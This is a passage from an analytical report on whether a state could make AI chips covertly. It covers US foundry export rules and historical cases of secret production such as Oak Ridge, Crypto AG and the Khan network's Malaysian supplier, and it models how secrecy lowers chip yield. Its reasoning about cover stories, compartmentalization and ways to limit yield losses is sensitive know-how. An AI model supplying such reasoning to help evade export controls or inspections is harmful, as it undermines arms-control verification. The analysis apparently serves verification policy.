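- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry could package the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains.
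- **Packaging by an approved company.** One of 24 approved packaging and testing companies could attest to the transistor count instead.

At N+3's density, 30 billion transistors would fit on about 265 square millimetres. A phone chip like the Kirin 9030, with at most 16 billion, could pass, but a package like the Ascend 950's could not. Sophgo's order would also have had trouble passing, because a 665-square-millimetre die exceeds 30 billion transistors at any density above about 45 million per square millimetre, which a 7 nm process can easily reach. As a Chinese company, Sophgo also could not have qualified as a trusted designer.

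Inspectors under an international agreement could use this approach. If they presumed that every large die from an advanced fab was an AI chip, the producer would have to prove that it was making graphics cards, and the staff's belief that it was would no longer matter. The presumption would not help against extra wafers of a declared AI chip, since the producer already admits that those are AI chips.

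The rule is still in force and is now stricter. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that in August 2026 a member of the US House of Representatives was still calling on the government to enforce it. A revision followed on 19 November 2026. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that designers can no longer use the two packaging routes if they or their ultimate parent companies are in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in Southeast Asia and splitting an AI chip into pieces that each fall below the transistor limit. These designers must now use the trusted-designer route or get a licence.

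Before the revision, TSMC could clear some Chinese designs by checking their technical characteristics itself. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC has now halted affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still order 28 and 40 nm chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Morales points out that the rule also threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. These are caught because the rule treats a design as suspect based on its process generation.

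Some details may still change. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments. In April, BIS (2026) extended the deadline for designers to apply to join the approved list to 31 December 2026. According to The Straits Times, TSMC is looking more closely at its customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including those of intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States and Europe. A false customer like the one in the Sophgo case would show up in this information, which the engineers in the fab do not see.

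## Production by people who did not know its purpose

Nobody has published what TSMC's engineers knew or guessed about the Sophgo order, so the best evidence on how people work without knowing the purpose comes from other industries. During the Second World War, the United States built the atomic bomb with about 125,000 workers, many of whom did not know what they were making. Sixty years later, a Malaysian machine shop made parts for a Libyan uranium plant, believing the parts were for the oil industry. In Switzerland, engineers designed cipher machines for a company that two foreign intelligence agencies secretly owned.

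### Operating the machines at Oak Ridge

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima needed uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated it from the heavier uranium-238 in machines called calutrons. Theodore Rockwell, an engineer on the project, explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"* (2007) that each machine vaporised uranium salts, gave the atoms an electric charge and sent them round a half-circle in a strong magnetic field. The heavier atoms swung out further and landed in a different receiver. An operator at a control panel adjusted several knobs to collect as much as possible. This was delicate work. At Berkeley, where the physicist Ernest Lawrence had developed the method from his cyclotrons, only people with doctorates could run those cyclotrons.

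According to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*, about 10,000 young women operated the calutrons. Many had come straight from high school. Their employers seem to have told them different things. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the plant, remembered several cover stories, including one about a petrol catalyst that would extend bombers' range. Rockwell also mentions a catalyst. The Department of Energy (2018) writes that the women were told only that their work was vital to the war.

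Nichols had feared that the plant would need hundreds or even thousands of PhDs. According to his recollections in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025), Lawrence's own team ran each new unit until they had found out how to operate it, and then Tennessee Eastman, the company that managed the plant, trained the women to take over. Nichols told Lawrence that the women were producing more than the PhDs. Lawrence replied that his people weren't trying, so Nichols told him to make them try, and the women won the resulting contest. Nichols gives no output figures and does not say how long the contest lasted. He thought the women won because they had learned the job like soldiers, while the scientists kept stopping to investigate every small movement of the dials. Rockwell remembered PhDs who offered to improve a unit's settings but made them worse, leaving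 the operator to correct them.

The contest compared people running machines that already worked. Lawrence's PhDs ran the new units, whose behaviour nobody yet understood, and they knew what they were separating. The National Park Service credits the women with reporting problems to a supervisor instead of trying to fix them, but this works only if somebody further up can find the cause. Operators in a covert fab could also run working machines and report problems, but the yield engineers would have to work out why a process was misbehaving, as Lawrence's team did.

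Some of the women were curious, and several told interviewers that colleagues had suddenly disappeared from their jobs, often after asking too many questions. The managers therefore kept the workforce ignorant partly by removing people who might have worked out the purpose, which gave those who remained a reason not to ask. The remaining workers learned the purpose on 6 August 1945, when the United States announced the bombing of Hiroshima. By then the plant had made about 140 pounds (64 kilograms) of uranium-235, enough for that one bomb.

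### A danger the plant's staff did not recognise

The physicist Richard Feynman writes in *Los Alamos From Below* that secrecy at Oak Ridge could have killed people. He was then a young group leader at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. He recalls that Los Alamos had sent Oak Ridge instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but the staff there never got the measurement right. Emilio Segrè, another physicist, insisted on going to see what they were doing. The army objected because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but eventually let him go. As he walked through the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. They told him they would handle the purified uranium in the same way.

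When a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If enough of the material is close together, the reaction sustains itself and gives off radiation that can kill anyone nearby. The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never contain that much purified material. But water slows neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split atoms. Feynman says a hundredth of the amount could be enough in water.

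Los Alamos sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to explain the danger. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* page on him confirms that he went to help with safety. He found that Segrè had missed part of the problem, because boxes of uranium stood on both sides of the same wall. The colonel in charge wanted him to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman answered that people could not obey rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless he could explain everything. The colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. After the explanation, the staff formed groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

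The colonel gave permission for a meeting of managers and technical staff, but the women at the control panels continued to work without an explanation. Even the technical staff needed to know the physics of uranium in water more than the design of the bomb, although a good engineer could probably guess the rest from the physics.

A chip fab is unlikely to face the same choice. Its gases and acids are equally poisonous whether the wafer carries phone chips or AI processors, so nobody has to reveal the product to keep the staff safe. But Feynman's argument about rules applies beyond safety. An engineer who has only a list of limits does not know what to do when something happens that the list doesn't cover, as it constantly does in yield learning.

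### Feynman's computing group

Feynman also told a story about people who worked much faster once they knew the purpose. Los Alamos used IBM punch-card machines, designed for business accounts, to calculate how an explosion would compress the bomb's core. Each machine did one kind of operation, such as adding or multiplying, and operators carried decks of cards between machines.

*The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) describes how programmers broke each equation into single operations and gave the operators a flow sheet and wiring diagrams for the machines. Finding the average of two numbers took 11 steps on three machines. An operator could do all this without knowing what the numbers represented. People who calculated by hand could work in the same way. According to the Nuclear Museum, Geoffrey Chew did calculations for the mathematician John von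 Neumann and plotted the results as curves without understanding what the equations were for.

Feynman says that the punch-card group finished only three problems in nine months. Many of its operators were young soldiers the army had selected for their engineering ability, but nobody had told them anything. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, then got permission for Feynman to give them a lecture on the purpose of the work. In the next three months they finished nine problems, nine times the earlier rate. They also worked through the night without supervision and invented better methods.

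One of these methods dealt with mistakes. A problem might go round the machines as a deck of 50 cards, and a mistake on one card spread to the cards next to it in the following cycle, then to their neighbours. The operators used to go back and repeat the work, until they realised they could take just the ten or so cards around the mistake, run this small deck through the machines more quickly, and put the corrected cards back into the main deck. They had to understand the calculation to think of this, but they did not have to know about the bomb, since the method would have worked just as well for calculating the blast from a mining charge.

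The operators learned from Feynman's lecture what the numbers meant, for instance that a higher pressure meant a larger release of energy. They also learned that they were helping to win the war. A convincing cover story could have supplied much of both. If Feynman had told them that they were working on a powerful conventional bomb, they might have worked nearly as hard.

Feynman's figures are his own recollection, from a talk long after the war. Archer broadly supports them, writing that the group went from less than one simulation a month to 12 between April and July 1945. That is three a month, the same final rate Feynman gave. Templeton, writing for the laboratory's research centre, describes a smaller improvement, from three months per calculation to less than three weeks, or a little over four times as fast.

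The lecture was probably not the only cause. Archer attributes much of the gain to a method for running up to three problems at once on cards of different colours, so that machines no longer stood idle, though the lecture may have led the operators to think of it. The laboratory had also started using better multiplying machines in November 1944. In January 1945 Feynman replaced the group's supervisor, Stanley Frankel, who had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he neglected the work. The first test of the bomb was due in July, which gave everyone a reason to hurry.

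The timing offers some support for Feynman's account. The group had both the new machines and the new supervisor by the end of January but completed nothing in March. However, Archer can say only that the lecture was "probably" in April, and he seems to have inferred this partly from the lack of completed work in March. If the lecture took place in February, it did not have the immediate effect that Feynman remembered.

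Secrecy also slowed the computing group because IBM did not know where its machines were going and so could not send anyone to assemble them. The army had to find one of the company's best repairmen, who was by then a soldier, and post him to Los Alamos. When he arrived, three days after the machines, Feynman, Frankel and a colleague had already put most of them together from the wiring plans. The staff of a covert fab could not assemble a lithography machine this way.

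### Szilard and Groves on compartmentalization

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's laboratory in Chicago, complained that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by stopping scientists from combining what they knew. He objected to the secrecy rules early, and in a note to the laboratory's head, Arthur Compton, Szilard (1942) mentions a memorandum he had written about them.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, defended the policy in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*. He wrote that each member knew his own part thoroughly, "and nothing more", in the line that gives Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025) its title. Groves believed that the policy protected the secret and also made people more productive, because they concentrated on their own jobs.

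The two men distrusted each other. In June 1943, security officers recommended ending the surveillance of Szilard because it had found nothing. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* records that Groves ordered them to continue, arguing that one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information. Szilard therefore had personal reasons to think badly of the rules, and Groves had reasons to defend them. Nobody can check either claim directly, because there was no second bomb project with looser rules for comparison.

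Groves and Szilard were also thinking of different workers. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of the project's many parts. Most of his workforce built and ran factories, and the calutron operators fit his argument well. Szilard was thinking of research, where nobody knows in advance which facts will be useful.

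Feynman's memories give Szilard some support. Before Los Alamos opened, his supervisor at Princeton sent him to Chicago to learn about each group's problem. He suggested a different method to one group, and his host used it to solve in half an hour a problem the group had worked on for three months. A single story proves little, since a clever visitor can also help a group that has no secrecy rules. But the project made an exception to its secrecy rules for its most inventive staff. When the theoretical physicists arrived at Los Alamos, a colleague told them everything the project's scientists had worked out about the bomb so far.

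Szilard always knew that he was working on a bomb, but he lacked the results of other groups, as did the staff at Oak Ridge who could not get their measurements right. These complaints count against isolating teams from one another, which a fab could do even if everyone in it knew the purpose. They are weaker evidence of what happens when people don't know the purpose but can still exchange technical information freely.

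### Centrifuge parts under an oil and gas cover story

In October 2003, officials searched the ship BBC China in the Italian port of Taranto and confiscated five containers bound for Libya. The containers held parts for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotopes. The wooden boxes carried the logo of Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff.

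Malaysian police describe the order in *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). B.S.A. Tahir, a businessman in Dubai, worked for the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani nuclear scientist who sold centrifuge technology to other countries. Tahir offered SCOPE what appeared to be legitimate work making parts for the oil and gas industry. He arranged for a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to join the company as a technical consultant in April 2002. Tinner chose the machine tools, recommended the aluminium and supplied the drawings. SCOPE's staff cut the metal to shape and sent 14 types of part to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

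Tinner took back each drawing when the part was finished and erased the files from the company's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this. He left the company in October 2003, the month of the search in Taranto, and took his computer's hard disk with him.

The work required skill, but the machinists could judge a part by checking its dimensions against the drawing, without knowing what it was for. Che Lokman Che Omar, the factory's manager, told the Taipei Times (2004) that the parts looked normal to him and that he had made many more difficult ones. He said 15 contract workers had done the job and left when it was over. A spokeswoman said the customer never told SCOPE what the parts were for and SCOPE never asked. The company did not check its customers' backgrounds.

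The evidence conflicts on whether the staff could have recognised the parts. The police showed photographs to experts at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and its nuclear research institute, who found it difficult to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The licensing board wrote that nobody could identify the device without seeing a large share of its parts together. But American and European officials told reporters that the parts were highly sophisticated and had few uses other than enriching uranium. Perhaps both were right, since an expert on centrifuges might recognise a shape that a general nuclear engineer would not.

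The network also kept the most revealing centrifuge part, a thin spinning tube called a rotor, away from SCOPE. The police noted that none of the confiscated parts were rotors. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* explains that another Malaysian company, close to SCOPE, made them. But a June 2002 invoice addressed to Tinner at SCOPE includes the stronger, export-controlled aluminium for these rotors, although the police had described SCOPE's aluminium as uncontrolled. Someone who handled the invoices and knew the export control lists would have had a clue that the machinists lacked.

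The claim that everyone at SCOPE was innocent deserves some suspicion. The company was defending itself, and the police were investigating a politically sensitive firm, since the majority shareholder of its parent company was the son of Malaysia's prime minister. In 2009 the US government sanctioned several people after determining that they had contributed to the nuclear effort "with requisite knowledge" (Federal Register, 2009). One of them was named on an invoice for aluminium delivered to SCOPE. That finding contradicts the police's conclusion that the management knew nothing. It does not concern the machinists, and nobody seems to have produced evidence that they suspected anything before the investigation.

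The parts seem to have been good. OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network* summarises a news report that called them high-quality. But the confiscated parts never went into a working centrifuge, so this judgement is based only on their appearance and measurements.

SCOPE resembles a fab whose engineers see only small pieces of a layout. The network had each workshop make a few parts for a believable customer, without showing it the assembled machine. This worked because a centrifuge is made of separate metal parts that different companies can produce. But an AI processor's arithmetic blocks are all on one die, and somebody in the plant has to see the whole die.

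### Engineers who found the flaws at Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments. In 1970 the American CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. The agencies made sure that most customers received machines with encryption weak enough for American and German codebreakers to break. The National Security Archive (2020) traces the purchase to an informal understanding between the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American codebreaker William Friedman. The CIA became the sole owner in 1994, according to the Crypto Museum, and sold off the company's assets in 2018.

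The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* reprints a Washington Post investigation based on internal CIA and BND histories and interviews with former staff. After the purchase of Crypto AG, only one member of its new board knew of the CIA's involvement. By 1975 the company had more than 250 employees, and executives often let them believe that the encryption designs came from Siemens, the German electronics company, which was in fact advising Crypto AG.

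This explanation satisfied the people who built, sold or repaired the machines, but not the engineers who studied the designs. Siemens's involvement could explain where an algorithm came from, but not why it was so weak or why the managers would not let anyone improve it.

Peter Frutiger, an engineer at Crypto AG, had long suspected that the company was working with German intelligence. He travelled to Damascus several times to deal with complaints about its machines, and apparently repaired their weaknesses without permission. The Americans noticed that they could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. In 1977 the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, who knew the secret, dismissed Frutiger. This angered the CIA, which would have preferred to keep him on the payroll and quiet.

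The following year Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, a talented electrical engineer. Officials at the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, warned that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, soon began testing the company's products and became convinced that they could break one machine's code by comparing only 100 characters of an encrypted message with the original text. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not read the messages. The factory had built 50 machines with the algorithm before the executives noticed. They sold those machines to banks, to keep them away from foreign governments, and went back to the weak algorithm for the rest.

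Wagner eventually told some of the researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government was imposing limits, and asked fewer questions. In 1979 the agencies also recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, and told him the truth. He delivered the rigged designs to the engineers as the company's scientific adviser, and his reputation discouraged them from challenging him. The agencies also began to hide the weaknesses better, because they wanted flaws that ordinary statistical tests would miss and that would look like mistakes if anyone found them.

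At Crypto AG, Caflisch and Spoerndli came to suspect that something was wrong, but they kept quiet and went on working. Caflisch stayed until 1995, and Spoerndli worked there for 16 years. Neither learned who really owned the company. Spoerndli said he had sometimes told himself that it might be for the best if the Americans knew what certain governments were doing. Employees who suspected nothing could still endanger the secret. Hans Buehler, a salesman who knew nothing, spent nine months in an Iranian prison from 1992 and began asking questions when he came home. He told his story to Swiss journalists, and at least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts. The operation still survived for another two decades.

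Crypto AG differs from a covert fab in that its owners wanted the product to have a defect, so every engineer who did the job well was working against them. The owners of a covert fab would want the chips to work. They would welcome an engineer like Caflisch who found and removed faults, and would never have to explain why she couldn't fix something. They would still have to worry about her curiosity, since an engineer good enough to find an obscure fault in a chip is probably good enough to notice what kind of chip it is.

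### Secrecy in China's chip projects

China already runs a secret project with thousands of engineers in the chip industry. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. The prototype was producing extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) relays the same findings.

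Reuters' unnamed sources described strict secrecy. One former ASML engineer received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using false names, and his employers told him to call them by those names. Nobody outside the compound was allowed to know what the team was building, or even that its members were there. In a separate group, about 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk.

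Huawei coordinates much of the wider effort. Employees on its chip teams often sleep at work and cannot go home during the week, and those with the most sensitive tasks have limited access to their phones. One source said the company keeps the teams apart and that they "don't know what the other teams work on".

The aliases hide who the engineers are, and the separation of Huawei's teams hides what their colleagues in other teams do. Neither stops people from knowing the purpose of their own work. The former ASML engineers must have known that they were building a lithography machine, because the project hired them for their knowledge of how to do it. The graduates almost certainly knew too, because they had pieces of such machines on their desks. Huawei's isolated teams may know little about the overall plan, but Reuters does not report that anyone told them anything false about their own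 task.

The project is therefore evidence that China can organise chip engineers in sealed groups and watch them closely, but not that the engineers can work without knowing what they are making. The aliases may not hide much from colleagues, since few people have the necessary experience and many of them have already met. The secrecy also failed in at least one respect, because several people who knew about the project talked to Reuters.

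### Routine work and problem solving

The calutron operators, the punch-card operators in their first months and SCOPE's machinists all had instructions to follow and a dial, a flow sheet or a drawing to check their work against. These cases give little reason to think that not knowing the purpose makes such people work worse, and at Oak Ridge the operators apparently did better than people who knew it.

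Ignorance caused trouble when something happened that the instructions did not explain. The staff at Oak Ridge could not correct their measurements or see that a tank of solution was dangerous, and the punch-card operators worked slowly until they understood the calculation. The missing knowledge was usually technical, and someone could have supplied most of it by explaining the physics or mathematics without revealing the purpose of the work. This would help a covert chip producer, because yield engineers mostly need geometry and test results, and the producer can give them accurate measurements while lying about what the product is.

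Crypto AG is the more worrying case for the producer. Its engineers had to understand the product to develop it, and they grew suspicious without a leak. The operation also lasted much longer than the others. Oak Ridge's calutrons ran for less than two years before the bombing of Hiroshima, and SCOPE shipped its last parts about 16 months after Tinner arrived. At Crypto AG, Frutiger had worked out the secret within seven years of the purchase. A fab that had to supply AI chips year after year would give its engineers more time to wonder about the product than the calutron operators had.

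All these cases are known only because somebody eventually revealed them, so they are a poor sample. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 covert factories did not tell their staff the purpose of the work, and that the staff worked it out in ten of them. If outsiders later learned about six of those ten factories but only one of the other ten, historians would know of seven cases. The staff would have seen through the cover story in six of the seven, or 86 per cent, although the true share was 50 per cent. A bias in this direction is plausible because secrets sometimes get out through employees who become suspicious.

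Another bias makes production by uninformed workers look more successful than it is. The calutron operators are famous because their plant produced the uranium for a bomb that worked. If secrecy ruined production elsewhere, the government responsible had no reason to publicize it and may have blamed the machines. The accounts may also be biased. SCOPE's managers benefited from saying that nobody knew, and former Crypto AG staff may remember their suspicions as stronger than they were before the revelations.

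## What ignorance costs in yield and output

Feynman's story about his computing group suggests that keeping people ignorant can greatly reduce output, but sorting punched cards is not much like raising yield in a fab. Studies of learning in chip factories have covered only ordinary companies, and none measured yield under deliberate secrecy, so they give only indirect evidence of how much secrecy would lower yield.

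### Learning takes engineers' time

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yield rises through deliberate work to improve it, not just because a fab processes more wafers. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, summarise an earlier version of that analysis, which used defect densities from fabs making memory, logic and custom chips. Fabs improved faster when managers assigned more engineering time to experiments and organised problem solving. Those that started with very high defect densities struggled to catch up, especially on the newest processes.

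This finding probably applies to a covert fab too. If secrecy kept half of the fab's engineers away from the covert product, that product would get fewer experiments and its yield would rise more slowly. But if the engineers could work on it under a false description, they would lose no time.

Semiconductor Digest describes a University of California, Berkeley, study in which fabs with the strictest process control tended to have higher yields than fabs that concentrated on removing particles. This is only a correlation, but it favors a covert producer, because process control depends on accurate measurements of films and lines, which engineers can make without knowing what the chip is for.

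### Knowledge lost between sites

Hatch and Mowery also found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only where they learned it, so a company loses that knowledge when it moves the process to another fab. Companies did better if they had a dedicated development plant, put it near the production fab and installed the same equipment in both. Part of the reason, according to Appleyard and colleagues, is that the documents transferred with a process often describe the recipe that worked but leave out the failed experiments, which are recorded only in an engineer's notebook or memory. Companies therefore send the engineers along with the documents.

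A state would lose this knowledge if it built a separate covert fab and banned the staff there from visiting the lawful one, but would keep all of it if it ran covert wafers through the fab where the process was developed. The loss comes from hiding the site, and would be the same if everyone there knew the purpose.

Appleyard and colleagues also followed two companies, under invented names, as each introduced a new process. One of them, Supreme Technologies, planned to have a process for a new memory chip running in its development fab within two years, but took three. Well into the second year, staff still had not settled the size of the memory cell. The chip's makers communicated badly with the people who packaged and tested it, and a distant packaging plant gave low priority to the small batches of test chips that the engineers were waiting for. These problems arose even though the company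 held daily, weekly and quarterly meetings about the project.

However, poor communication was probably not the main cause of the delay. The managers blamed the decision to develop such an ambitious process and a new product together, and about 90 per cent of the process steps were new, compared with the usual 50 to 55 per cent. The slow packaging plant is still a warning for a covert producer, because people who don't know why a batch matters may leave it waiting.

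The other company, Multiplex Electronics, made logic chips and transferred its processes between fabs carefully. A team of 20 to 30 people organised each transfer, and engineers from the receiving fab spent six months to a year at the original one. Both fabs partly processed more than 200 test wafers to check that the results matched. The receiving engineers got a large binder of specifications, including a section on failure patterns, and could not change a step without data and official approval. The company expected them to reach a yield within 1 per cent of the original fab's, but Appleyard and colleagues give this as a target, not a measured result.

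A covert producer could copy most of this system, because the engineers exchanged information about the process and had little say over the product. The producer would have to let them travel, compare results and talk for months, which would be a security risk. The system also took Multiplex about six years to build.

### Problems that need outsiders

In *Knowledge transfer and the limits to profitability*, Weber and Von Hippel (2001) collected 69 cases from 37 experts in which the chip industry had solved a problem with yield, processes or equipment. From these cases they sampled 398 points at which a company using a technology could have worked with its supplier. At each point, the company with the problem, almost always the chipmaker, chose who would work on it and where.

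In a later paper also called *Knowledge transfer and the limits to profitability*, Weber (2002) concluded that chipmakers and their suppliers each hold knowledge the other needs, and that they can't share it fast enough to prevent heavy losses. They reduce the losses by sending experts to each other's sites, which has created a shortage of experts. Weber recommended tools for diagnosing and repairing machines over the internet.

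A covert producer would have less freedom than these chipmakers to choose who solves a problem. A supplier's engineer can repair an etching machine without knowing what the wafers are for, but he works for another company, may be a foreigner, and would see how busy the plant was. Remote diagnosis would keep him out of the building but send data about the machine to his employer. If the producer refused both, its own staff would have to work out what the supplier already knew. Weber's cases can't show how often they would fail, because the experts described only problems that somebody had solved.

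### Foundries and integrated companies

Foundries offer the best evidence that a fab can do without much knowledge of its products. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's yields are lower than those of TSMC, Intel and Samsung. TSMC is also a foundry, so limited knowledge of customers' designs can't by itself explain SMIC's lower yields.

The separation does make some problems harder to solve, though. Macher (2006), in *Technological Development and the Boundaries of the Firm*, compared integrated chip companies with specialised ones. The integrated companies did better on complex problems that were hard to define, and the specialised companies did better on simple, well-defined ones. A worn etching chamber is a well-defined problem once the wafer maps point to it. A processor failure that appears only after hours of heavy calculation is much harder to define, and a fab that knew little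 about the processor's use would be at a disadvantage.

Macher's comparison applies only partly to a covert programme. Companies also differ in size and product range, and he found that both affected performance. Separate companies may have conflicting interests, while a government could order its design team to help the fab. On the other hand, foundry engineers often know what they are making because their customers announce it. High yields at TSMC therefore show that a fab can succeed without the full design, but they don't show that it could do so if its engineers didn't know the purpose.

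### Learning from one product to the next

*Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) analyses ten years of weekly data from a factory that makes high-technology hardware components. Productivity improved when the factory made several generations of its main product together, partly because staff applied what they had learned on older generations to newer ones. The researchers found no significant transfer of learning between the main product and physically very different ones. Making many customised versions of the same product lowered productivity.

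A security officer might want to give each new version of a secret chip an unrelated code name and a fresh team, so that nobody could follow its development. That would lose the kind of learning that helped this factory most. It is less clear how much a covert AI processor would benefit from work on a lawful phone chip. The two would share a process, so they would have more in common than the unrelated products in the study, but lessons from one chip don't always help much with another, even when the two are closely related. Egelman and colleagues cite earlier work on seven generations of memory chips, in which knowledge passed between generations in five cases but made a substantial difference in only two.

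### A model of slower learning

None of these studies gives a percentage by which secrecy would slow yield learning, but a model can show how much a given slowdown would reduce output. It makes sense to vary the speed of learning in such a model. In *Yield learning and the sources of profitability in semiconductor manufacturing*, Weber (2002) used a numerical model and found that learning speed affected profit more than any other factor, including extra fab capacity, smaller dies and a lower final defect density.

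Suppose that a new process starts with D₀ = 0.5 defects per square centimetre and improves towards a floor of D₁ = 0.1. The excess above the floor halves every h months, so after t months the defect density is

D(t) = D₁ + (D₀ − D₁) × 2^(−t/h)

The Poisson formula gives the yield of a die with area A at that moment, exp(−A × D(t)). If the fab starts the same number of wafers every month for T months, its average yield is

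Ȳ = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ exp(−A × D(t)) dt

The table uses a die of 4.0 square centimetres, like the Ascend 950's, and a period of 24 months. The 6-month halving time in the first row is for a fab with no secrecy. That figure and the slowdowns are assumptions.

| Time for the excess defects to halve | Average yield over 24 months | Yield at month 24 | Working dies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 42% | 61% | None |
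| 7.5 months | 38% | 56% | 10% |
| 9 months | 35% | 52% | 18% |
| 12 months | 30% | 45% | 29% |
| 18 months | 24% | 36% | 42% |
| Never | 14% | 14% | 68% |

If learning takes twice as long, the fab loses about 29 per cent of its working dies. Appleyard and colleagues point out that the cost of each working die rises by a larger percentage than the yield falls, because the same manufacturing cost is spread over fewer working dies. In their example, a 20 per cent loss of yield raises the cost per working die by 25 per cent. A 29 per cent loss raises it by about 41 per cent.

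Die size changes the result a great deal. The next table compares halving times of 6 and 12 months for three Huawei dies.

| Die | Average yield, 6 months | Average yield, 12 months | Working dies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 (1.4 cm²) | 73% | 65% | 11% |
| Ascend 950 (4.0 cm²) | 42% | 30% | 29% |
| Ascend 910C (6.65 cm²) | 25% | 14% | 44% |

A covert producer that expected secrecy to slow its engineers would therefore have another reason to build its processor from small dies. The losses would also be smaller if defects clustered. The loss for the Ascend 950 die drops from 29 to about 20 per cent under the negative binomial formula with strong clustering (an α of 2).

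The maturity of the process matters even more. If engineers had already reduced the defect density to 0.2 on lawful chips before covert production began, doubling the time it takes to halve the defect density would reduce the number of working 4.0 cm² dies by only about 8 per cent. A state could therefore do the difficult learning openly on phone chips and start the secret product late. The 8 per cent estimate is somewhat low because it leaves out systematic defects specific to the new layout.

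Ignorance could also leave some of those defects permanently unsolved. Suppose the engineers learn at the normal speed but can't get below 0.15 defects per square centimetre, because nobody who understands the layout is available to find the last few causes. The average yield over 24 months is then 36 per cent, a loss of 14 per cent. This is a smaller loss than a slowdown causes over the same period, but a slow fab eventually catches up, while the fab with unsolved defects stays at a yield of about 55 per cent as its rival approaches 67 per cent.

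### How large the slowdown might be

Secrecy would have to interfere a great deal with the work to double the halving time. Suppose that finding and fixing one cause of failure normally takes 12 weeks, three for diagnosis and nine waiting for corrected wafers to go through the fab. If secrecy doubled the time for diagnosis, because engineers had to request each picture of the layout from a trusted colleague, the cycle would take 15 weeks, which is 25 per cent longer. The halving time would then be 7.5 months and the loss 10 per cent. Diagnosis would have to take 15 weeks instead of three to double the cycle. These figures are invented too, but waiting for wafers takes up much of the time in any advanced fab, and secrecy doesn't slow the machines.

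The slowdown would depend mostly on the cover story. The story about lawful AI chips should cause hardly any delay, because engineers could still use the full design. A story about graphics chips would cause some delay whenever a failure depended on how the processor was really used. Strict compartmentalization, with the layout restricted to a few people, might add 25 to 50 per cent to the halving time. The story about 28 nm car chips would be the worst choice, because process engineers working from false measurements might learn almost nothing, as in the last row of the first table.

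### Comparison with SMIC

Even without concealment, SMIC's 7 nm-class processes have poor yields, according to Patel and colleagues, who blame immature technology, export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as the Ascend's. SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly small share of its advanced capacity in 2025 because smaller phone processors made better business sense.

Their production forecasts imply a rough range of possible yields. If memory were no obstacle, they thought Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, which would take at least 10 million working dies. In their baseline forecast, Ascend dies take up at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month. At 80 dies per wafer, about half would have to work. If SMIC used all 60,000 of the advanced wafers they expect it to make each month, a yield of about 17 per cent would be enough. Packaging losses would raise both figures.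 The range is so wide that an outside analyst could not tell whether secrecy or ordinary production problems were slowing a fab.

Huawei has also accepted losses of this size for other reasons. It sold chips with the larger, lower-yielding dies for years before moving to smaller ones. TSMC's better yields made that easier.

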